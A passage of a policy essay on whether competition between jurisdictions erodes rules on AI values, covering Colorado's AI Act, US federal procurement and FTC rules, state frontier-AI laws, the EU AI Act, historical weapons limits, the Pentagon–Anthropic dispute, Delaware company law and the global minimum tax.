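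The fear of losing companies did affect politicians. In April 2026 Polis signed an open letter in which 230 business and technology leaders complained that investors saw Colorado as "less predictable and less competitive". But he told the *Wall Street Journal* that "far more" companies were arriving than leaving, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the original law, called the threats to relocate "a scare tactic".

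In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised to narrow the law, nearly two years before xAI and the Justice Department went to court, so worry about business predated the lawsuit. Until then, however, that worry had produced only a delay. The legislature passed a replacement three weeks after the federal government intervened, with the June deadline approaching and a task force's draft already available. Competition between states probably explains why Colorado wanted to weaken its law, and the lawsuit may have influenced the timing.

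### The federal rule for AI purchases

The administration that attacked Colorado's rule has also made its own rule on AI values. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. In December 2025, Vought's memorandum M-26-04 turned those principles into purchasing requirements.

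The first principle, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model may therefore write a partisan speech for an official who asks for one. The exception for visible judgments is harder to interpret, and a vendor might argue that it covers any disclosed slant.

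Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. New contracts must include the requirements, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where feasible, no later than when they extend those contracts. An agency that isn't satisfied with the minimum documents can ask for more, such as the results of tests that compare a model's answers to matching questions about opposing political positions.

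An agency can also ask which changes a developer made to comply with any other government's rules. These would include political restrictions required by China, as well as changes made for the European Union or Colorado. The memorandum doesn't penalise such changes in themselves, but a developer that altered its model to satisfy a state's rule on bias might have to defend the change to a federal customer.

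The memorandum exempts national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. Agencies also don't have to apply the principles to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, although they should check how well those models follow the principles. Exempting free models is practical because an agency that downloads one has no vendor to hold to a contract. But it makes the rule weakest for models that a foreign government, such as China's, may have influenced, unless another policy bars agencies from using them.

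A rule that covers only government purchases faces much less competitive pressure than a rule on all sales. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from federal agencies and $10 billion from everyone else, and a neutral version of its model would cost $5 million a year to make. It will make that version for the government and can sell a different one to other customers. If the neutral version cost $200 million a year, the developer would give up its federal sales and still keep 99 percent of its revenue. In neither case does the rule give it a reason to leave the country, and a foreign rival that wanted the contracts would face the same terms. If the required model were slightly worse or more expensive, taxpayers would bear the loss.

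The rule is easy to keep because it covers only the AI that agencies buy, which is a small part of the AI that Americans use. The memorandum does not require a company to sell the public the same model. A company might do so to avoid paying for a second version, but developers can make a model politically neutral cheaply and late in development.

In a proposal from the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces consumer protection law, argued that a company may be deceiving consumers if it distorts its AI system's answers to achieve ideological goals that it doesn't disclose. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency would pursue such companies under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. That would extend part of the federal values rule from government purchases to the whole American market without a vote in Congress.

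### State laws that lasted

Trump also tried to stop states from making AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list objectionable ones and threatened to withhold some federal grants. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including in Republican states. The White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money on its own initiative, though the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado.

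Three U.S. states have passed laws regulating the developers of the most advanced AI models, and all three laws have survived so far. The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
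| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

Few of the rules in these three laws concern AI values. A developer must explain how it will keep its models from contributing to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and report what goes wrong. It may therefore train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But the developer writes the framework itself, and none of the laws specifies what a model should favour or whether it may flatter, deceive or take sides.

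These laws' survival is therefore only indirect evidence that a values rule could last. They also require relatively little of the companies they cover. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the largest ones were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Compliance costs barely rise with the number of users. Competition and lobbying also influenced the laws before they passed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and New York's governor insisted on changes that reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

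The Associated Press reports that state legislators have generally turned to narrower AI bills after governors vetoed or stalled broad ones they considered too hard on the industry, including attempts to hold developers responsible for biased systems. Many of the new bills concern disclosure or catastrophic risk. States have also been passing laws on how chatbots may treat children, and some of those laws limit a system's conduct more directly than Colorado's law on discrimination did. The shift therefore does not necessarily mean that states can no longer sustain rules on AI values.

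Minnesota went further and banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of real people. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech. In September a federal judge let the state enforce the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) explains that the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm. The company has appealed, so the constitutional question remains open, but Minnesota has not backed down.

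The rules that states kept or added have broad public support and affect a small part of most companies' business. Colorado's duty drew many more opponents because it applied to banks, hospitals, employers and schools as well as AI developers. Its subject was also more divisive. Americans disagree sharply about how far companies should go to prevent unequal outcomes between races, whereas the White House said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children, and hardly any politician wants to defend software that makes fake nude images of people.

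### Europe's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a clearer values rule than most American laws. Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The Act also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

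Europe's ban on manipulative AI systems is narrower than it sounds. Regulators have to show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person then did something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that flatters a fifteen-year-old into talking for another hour could violate New York's law through the flattery alone, but under Europe's, regulators would also have to prove these effects. The high threshold makes the ban easy for companies to accept, because few depend on manipulation that does demonstrable and serious harm.

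European politicians have worried more about the act's rules for high-risk systems. These rules apply to much the same areas as Colorado's law, including recruitment, credit and education, and require risk management, suitable data, detailed records and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. It would have let companies wait for technical standards before complying with the high-risk rules. The rules would have started by December 2027 at the latest for most of these systems, instead of in August 2026, and by August 2028, instead of in August 2027, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

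The Commission wanted to reduce costs and help European companies compete, so competitive pressure played a part. The bodies writing the standards were also badly behind schedule, and companies couldn't easily follow standards that hadn't been finished. A jurisdiction with no rivals might have allowed some delay for that reason alone. The Commission didn't propose to repeal the high-risk rules, and it left the ban on manipulation unchanged.

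Since August 2, 2026, it has also had powers over the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The duties it enforces with these powers mostly concern documentation, copyright and severe risks rather than a model's values.

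The Commission may find it easier to be strict with general-purpose developers because most of the large ones are American. The high-risk rules, by contrast, would impose compliance costs on many European employers, banks and manufacturers, and their governments hear from them directly. If this does affect how strict the Commission is, competition threatens a rule most when the costs fall on a jurisdiction's own companies, and much less when they fall on foreign firms that want to keep selling there.

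### Competitive loss, argument and ideology

When the Justice Department joined the case against Colorado, one of its officials, Brett Shumate, said that "America's success in the AI race will depend on removing barriers to innovation". Another official, Harmeet Dhillon, objected in the same press release to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson also linked the proposal against ideological AI to "expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence".

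The race with China is a weak reason to repeal a law like Colorado's. The state has less than 2 percent of the American population, and its law dealt mainly with how banks, employers and others use AI to make decisions about people. Repealing it would hardly change how quickly an American laboratory could train its next model. And if a country weakens its safeguards to get ahead, its rival may catch up within months, as Abiri argues in reply to the "Regulation Sacrifice".

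Abiri's reply doesn't address a governor's worry about losing companies to Texas. If a company builds its new offices in Austin instead of Denver, Colorado loses the jobs whether or not the United States keeps its lead over China. Blake Scholl, whose company Boom Supersonic builds aircraft near Denver, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Texas and North Carolina were courting it and that "we might leave". Such competition could harm a state, though the Colorado figures don't show that the AI law caused much of it.

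Opponents of state rules have a better argument about their combined cost. One state's requirements may be cheap to meet, but a company that has to satisfy fifty different definitions of discrimination could spend a great deal on lawyers and separate versions of its products. Polis made this point when he signed the 2024 law, and he later told the *Journal* that he generally agreed with the White House about overriding state AI laws. But Congress could solve this problem with either a strict national rule or a weak one, so the cost is a reason to have a uniform rule but gives little guidance on which values that rule should contain.

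The administration's choice of targets suggests that ideology matters at least as much as cost. It tolerates state rules on chatbots for children, some of which forbid profitable conduct, and it requires political neutrality from its own suppliers. The FTC kept citing Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law that coerces companies into ideological answers even after the legislature had repealed the duty in question and the law could no longer put any company at a disadvantage.

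A supporter of the administration's view would answer that the federal principles require only truthfulness, whereas Colorado's duty would have forced companies to falsify their results. That could be right in some cases, such as if a lender had to ignore information that predicts default. In other cases, a system may discriminate because its data are poor, and correcting it would make it more accurate. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, disputes the FTC's legal position, arguing that the agency has no authority to override state laws and hasn't shown how obeying one could deceive consumers.

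## Limits on weapons under military rivalry

Dafoe's account of selection among states and the broader case for a worldwide enforcer both rely heavily on military rivalry, because a lost war may be impossible to undo. If that case is right, a limit on a useful weapon should collapse soon after a capable rival ignores it. Many of the limits that governments have tried to set on weapons over the centuries collapsed, but a few lasted even while a rival was cheating.

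### Japan's guns

Japan is the most famous example of a country that gave up a weapon it already knew how to use. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), and *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979) summarises it. Portuguese sailors brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. By 1575 one side could bring 10,000 gunners to a single battle. But a peasant with a gun and a little training could kill a samurai who had practised swordsmanship all his life. From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who had united the country, made gunmaking a state monopoly and permitted very little of it. Guns gradually fell out of use, and Perrin took this as proof that people can control a technology.

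Historians of Japan mostly reject this account. Enomoto's *Giving Up the Gun?* (2018) reports that guns remained common in the countryside, where villagers used them against boar and deer. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns, while warriors owned only 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, the lord of Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them. Warriors kept guns too. Galindo García's *Tools and regalia* (2026) describes how firearms took on roles ranging from tools to regalia, depending on who owned them.

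War with guns did nearly disappear in Japan, and with it the effort to improve them. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year by 1700. The Japanese knew of the flintlock from 1643 but never adopted it widely, although it replaced the matchlock in Europe. In *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, the blogger lupusyonderboy quotes historians who disagree about the cause. Peter Lorge thinks peace made guns irrelevant, while Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately ended their manufacture and improvement, which kept guns from the regional lords.

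Both explanations depend on the shogunate's power over the whole country. It held the lords' families hostage, limited their fortresses and controlled their foreign trade. In 1610 it threatened to wipe out any village that used guns in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding between lords and villagers not to shoot at each other, partly because a lord who fired on protesters would have lost his legitimacy. But they reached it under a ruler who could punish both. Within Japan, the case fits the view that an enforcer can stop an arms race. The shogunate could not compel other countries, however, and its limits on weapons lasted because no foreign power seriously tried to invade for two centuries. Watt objected at the time that a closed country at peace was poor evidence for Perrin's general claim.

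In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with four American ships. According to *Commodore Perry sails into Tokyo Bay* (2010), Japanese officials refused to speak to him until he threatened to attack, and he came back the next year with nine ships and got a treaty. British warships bombarded the capital of the Satsuma domain in 1863. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, describes a contest held before Satsuma's lord in February 1865. Experts with matchlocks fired repeatedly at a metal target 200 yards away and mostly missed, while an eleven-year-old with an American rifle drove every bullet halfway into the metal. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns from foreign merchants in 1867 and 1868 and helped overthrow the shogunate.

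The Tokugawa limits slowed Japan's growth, but this did little harm while no outside power could exploit the widening gap. When Western warships arrived, Japan faced the whole accumulated disadvantage at once. The shogunate fell, but Japan kept its independence, partly because Western merchants were willing to sell it modern rifles. A country that had held back its military AI could hope for a similar recovery only if someone would sell it better systems or it could copy them in time. It couldn't hope for two centuries of isolation, because its rivals could already reach it with missiles and through computer networks.

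### Poison gas

European armies gave up poison gas while they were still enemies, but their first attempt failed. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to use shells whose sole purpose was to spread poisonous gas. Germany released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in April 1915, and Britain responded with gas that September. By 1918, gas had killed or injured about a million people.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas but not its possession, and many governments joined on condition that they could retaliate. Italy then used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against armies that couldn't retaliate with gas. Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks during the Second World War, yet none of them used gas against the others on the battlefield. This record fits well with the argument by Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence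 and Arms Control*, that fear of reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war.

Two other explanations are harder to separate from this one. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks, and a change of wind can blow it back, so a well-equipped army gives up less than it seems to by not using it. Most people also find gas repugnant. That didn't stop Italy from using it, or Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but it may help explain why most countries later went further and gave up their stocks, and with them the ability to retaliate in kind.

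Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, visit chemical plants and have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023. The treaty hasn't prevented all violations. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and in 2018 Britain blamed Russian operatives for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Other members imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats, but they did not start making chemical weapons again, because they had little to gain from it and had other ways to retaliate.

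### The secret Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. His advisers doubted their military value, because they act slowly and unpredictably and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A cheap means of mass killing would also have helped weaker countries more than it helped the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention, which followed in 1972, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors.

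The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

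*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) likens the Biological Weapons Convention's verification problems to those that limits on military AI would face, and warns that such limits may add little security if nobody can check compliance. The convention failed to restrain Moscow, but the American ban outlasted some twenty years of Soviet cheating with nobody to enforce it. No president restarted production, even after US officials publicly raised their suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980.

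That is strong evidence against the claim that military rivalry destroys every one-sided limit. It is also an easy case, because the Soviet programme gave Moscow no advantage large enough to overcome American nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that the limited strategic value of chemical and biological weapons made restraint easier, whereas AI is extremely valuable to both armed forces and economies. The comparison seems right for AI as a whole but is less convincing for particular uses, some of which generals may find as unattractive as Nixon's advisers found anthrax.

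### Why some limits last

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record by how much governments want a limit and whether they can make it work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising they think it is. An agreement also needs a clear line, militaries able to stay behind it, a way to notice violations, and preferably few parties. "No gas" is a clear line. Between the world wars, governments also agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Submarines had no room for those crews and were easy to sink on the surface, and the limit collapsed in the Second World War.

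Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important factor, though they think it is too simple to say that governments only ban useless weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a model that shows why it matters so much. One state promises not to arm, and the other rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the promise can hold without inspections if

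[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that one can offer the other for complying. *G* is how much better off a cheat would be after arming successfully than after being caught, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

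With the invented values *λ* = 0.2, *S* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, the chance of detection that the agreement needs changes sharply with the weapon's value.

| Gain from arming successfully (*G*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 84% |
| 25 | No chance is high enough |

Biological weapons were probably close to the first row for the United States. A weapon that promised victory would be in the last.

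Inspections can make it easier to detect violations, but they also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. In the early 1930s the British navy opposed inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided the problem by limiting only the largest warships, which spies could monitor during construction. The treaty restrained spending on those ships for more than a decade, although the same governments kept arming in other ways.

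The great powers made no similar agreement on aircraft, because a factory that built airliners could soon switch to bombers. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers could have made limits on armoured forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have been far too expensive. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that governments face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. This dilemma is acute for AI.

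Recent events in Europe suggest that whether a weapons ban survives depends on the danger a country faces as well as on the weapon. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines has more than 160 members, but Russia never joined. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania kept the ban for years despite bordering a well-armed non-member. In 2025, with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in its fourth year, all five gave notice that they would leave. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. Military pressure therefore led several countries to abandon a humanitarian rule, but only after an invasion had come to seem possible.

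### Weapons that choose their own targets

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows these weapons but requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define what level is appropriate. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attack under human supervision don't need this approval.

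This comes fairly close to a values rule for weapons, because it limits what a system may do without a person's judgment. It is also flexible enough to survive. If a war made human approval too slow, the Pentagon could decide that less human judgment was appropriate without changing the text.

A strict requirement for human approval could put a military at a serious disadvantage in battle. A drone that has to wait for an operator's permission can't attack once the enemy jams its radio link, while one that selects its own target can. The two drones may look identical, and a software update could turn one into the other. Limits on autonomous weapons therefore lack two conditions that Scharre and Lamberth consider important, which are that the weapon has little military value and that violations are visible.

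Governments discussed limits on autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, explains that all 128 parties had to agree. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but Russia's objections prevented that. The parties will instead try to "elaborate by consensus" a text that may not be legally binding.

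Experts have two years to write a text of rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the U.N. decision as progress, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the effort to establish rules has stalled. Both are partly right, because governments have a deadline for a text but haven't agreed to make it binding.

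Governments' positions on banning autonomous weapons closely follow the weapons' military value to them. A government that has none loses little from a ban and gains some protection, while the United States and Russia would give up something they expect to use. The majority that favors a ban could write a treaty without those two countries, as other governments did for landmines. The treaty might discourage sales and increase the stigma around the weapons, but the countries most able to build them would remain outside it.

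In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on one narrower limit, affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections or penalties. Each country has its own strong reason to follow the principle, since a machine's mistake could start a war that destroys the country, and the advantage of letting a machine decide is doubtful.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

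Some limits on military AI come from the companies that supply it. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US armed forces wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic broke down. OpenAI said its agreement ruled out similar uses, but it accepted the Pentagon's demand to use the models for all lawful purposes.

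Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, with opposite results so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). In mid-November the September ruling still stood.

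The dispute is weak evidence about whether Congress would drop a law on military AI to keep up with a rival, because no legislature had adopted the two limits. They were terms that a company wanted from a customer, and the government could reject them without repealing any rule of its own. An official could consistently believe that people should approve every lethal attack and that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide this. The argument that persuaded the appeals court also concerned the company's influence over its models, not an advantage that China would gain from the limits. A supporter of the worldwide-enforcer view might see the dispute as a state stripping values out of its AI for military reasons, but that goes too far.

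Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence about limits that depend on a supplier. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and buy from its competitors, so the company's refusal could keep only Claude, not AI in general, out of certain uses. The same would be true if the limit were in the model's training instead of the contract, because a military customer could order a version without it. A law that bound every supplier would be much harder to get around, but the armed forces could ask for an exemption before it passed.

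Governments have usually exempted their armed forces from rules on AI values, as the American, European and Chinese rules show. This is the main reason military rivalry has done little damage to those rules. A civilian rule with such an exemption can survive for a long time, provided developers can cheaply make one version of their AI for the public and another for the army.

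## Earlier races in company law, tax, pollution, labour and banking

Once governments exempt their armed forces from a rule on AI values, the remaining pressure on the rule is mostly commercial, and commercial races have a much longer history than AI does. A race to the bottom requires businesses to move, or seem ready to move, when a rule costs them money, and governments to weaken their rules in response. Most researchers have measured only one of these, which is partly why they disagree about whether such races happen.

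### Delaware

An American company can choose which state's law governs the relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever its offices are. It can later switch to another state's law with a vote and some paperwork, without moving any employees. According to Wikipedia, New Jersey began to attract companies in 1890 with a permissive law and low fees, and Delaware copied it. When Governor Woodrow Wilson tightened New Jersey's law in 1913, companies turned to Delaware. About half of America's public companies are now incorporated there and pay the state an annual franchise tax.

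In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that Delaware, "a pygmy among the 50 states", was making national corporate policy to raise revenue. Managers largely decide where a company incorporates, so he expected a state that wanted incorporation fees to favour managers over shareholders. He called for federal minimum standards.

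Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware's law let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then struggle to raise money or be taken over. Managers would therefore choose laws that investors liked. Roberta Romano added in 1985 that Delaware's dependence on franchise tax made its promises believable, because it had more to lose than other states if companies became dissatisfied. She also found that states which raised more of their revenue from this tax adopted new company laws sooner.

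*The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (Kahan, 2023) reviews the attempts to settle the argument. Share prices rose by about 1 percent when companies announced a move to another state, which seems to support Winter. But shareholders have to approve such moves, so the result is weak evidence about moves that managers prevented. Robert Daines found that the stock market valued Delaware companies more highly, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian confirmed this but found no significant difference after 1996.

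Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells tested Cary's charge more directly by scoring shareholders' rights from 1899 onwards with three indexes. Two of the indexes declined modestly in Delaware. They also declined in Illinois and in a model law that many states copy, although neither Illinois nor the model law's drafters were competing hard for companies. Something other than competition may therefore have caused the decline.

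US states may not have raced much to attract incorporations. Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in the early 2000s that only Delaware was seriously competing, because most other states would have earned almost nothing from attracting more. Nevada later became a smaller competitor. It raised its maximum franchise tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003 and attracted some companies that wanted very lax rules.

Competition became much more intense in 2024, after a Delaware court struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. In March 2025 Delaware passed Senate Bill 21, which made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with their own companies. Previously, courts closely reviewed such deals unless independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both approved them. Now either approval is enough for most deals. Kahan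 and Rock (2026), in *The New Political Economy of Delaware Corporate Lawmaking*, attribute the change partly to the rise of companies whose founders have enough votes to credibly threaten to leave. A law firm that helped draft the bill said Delaware needed it to remain "the preeminent jurisdiction for incorporation".

Delaware's Senate Bill 21 may have cost investors money. *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform* (Khoo and Tallarita, 2025) compared the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with the 1,000 largest incorporated in other states. It found that when Delaware announced the bill, its companies lost about 1.4 percent of their value relative to the others, or roughly $700 billion. Companies that gave insiders extra votes lost a further 2.3 percent. But *Were shareholders harmed by Senate Bill 21's amendments* (Dolgoff and Duarte-Silva, 2025) found no discernible effect. The disagreement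 is hard to resolve because other news can easily cause a difference of 1 or 2 percent over a few days.

Few companies left Delaware. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that moved their incorporation out of the state between January 2024 and July 2026, and five that moved in. About 3,600 American companies of that size trade on the main exchanges. Delaware's share of new listings rose from 77 percent in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026, although SpaceX, by far the largest, chose Texas. Delaware doesn't seem to have stopped the departures by weakening its law. Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* reports that their pace had not materially slowed by early 2026, though the firm has an interest because some of its partners worked on the competing Texas law.

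Delaware seems to have changed its law mainly because it feared departures, much as Colorado did. Analysis Group put the state's net loss from the start of 2024 to mid-2025, a few months after the change, at only 11 large companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Charter Competition* (2017) argues that this kind of competition can produce only deregulation, and that voters can't regulate companies effectively until they have ended it. That conclusion depends on an unusual arrangement in which every other state agrees to apply the law of the place where a company is incorporated, so companies can escape a state's company law with some paperwork. New York applies its own law to any chatbot developer with users there. If it applied the law of the developer's home state instead, developers would soon move to a state with lenient rules.

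Winter's argument also applies only partly to AI. Investors can pay less for shares when a law puts them at risk, and customers can pay less for an AI adviser that might deceive them, but a child whom a chatbot manipulates has no such influence on the price.

### A floor under corporate tax

The average worldwide corporate tax rate set by law fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to under 24 percent in the early 2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano tested whether competition was responsible, using data on 21 rich countries from 1983 to 1999. They found that when the average rate in other countries fell by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. Competition drove down the rate, which was the part of the tax that investors could most easily compare, but revenue held up much better. In rich countries, corporate tax raised at least as large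 a share of national income in the early 2020s as in 1980, partly because governments had removed deductions and more businesses had become companies.

In July 2021, 130 countries backed a plan for a minimum corporate tax rate, which they later set at 15 percent for large multinational companies. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the United States had been taking part in a "self-defeating international tax competition".

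The 15 percent minimum tax doesn't rely on every country to raise its rate. Suppose a company earns $100 million in a tax haven that charges 5 percent, which leaves its tax $10 million below the minimum. The haven can collect that amount through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and failing that, other countries where the group operates can. The company pays about $15 million in any case, so the haven gains nothing by staying at 5 percent and has a reason to collect the money itself. Exemptions for payroll and equipment complicate the real calculation, but the incentive is the same.

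This arrangement can constrain a small haven without a world tax authority, but the United States was a much harder case. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress considered Section 899, which Grant Thornton describes as a retaliatory tax measure. That June the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt American companies from the two rules that let foreign governments collect a missing top-up. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the negotiations, announced detailed terms on January 5, 2026. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the stated reason was that American law already taxes these companies' domestic and foreign profits robustly enough. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at slightly under 15 percent, but a company can meet it by averaging its taxes across countries.

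A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* explains that American groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes despite the exemption, so a haven with such a tax still collects its $10 million. But the haven now has less reason to keep the tax. If it repeals the tax, no other foreign government can collect the money from an American company, and the haven can again offer that company a lower bill, subject to whatever the United States charges. Bloomberg Government's *'Side by Side' Global Tax Deal Tests Pillar Two's Staying Power* (2026) calls the package a pragmatic attempt to preserve the system, with limits.

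The minimum tax is the nearest thing in economic regulation to a worldwide floor, and a sufficiently powerful country obtained an exemption within four years. The floor stayed in place for other countries' companies, which is evidence that one defection need not bring down the whole system. The same mechanism would be harder to build for a rule on AI values, because a government can collect tax that another leaves uncollected, but it can forbid another country's manipulative chatbots only in its own market.

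### Why polluters mostly stay

Economists distinguish the pollution haven effect from the pollution haven hypothesis. *Environmental Regulations and International Competitiveness*, by Cherniwchan, Copeland and Taylor, defines the effect as a loss of competitiveness in a country's industries caused by stricter rules. It defines the hypothesis as the much stronger claim that freer trade moves dirty production to poor countries because their rules are weak. The effect could be real but too small to decide where most factories go.

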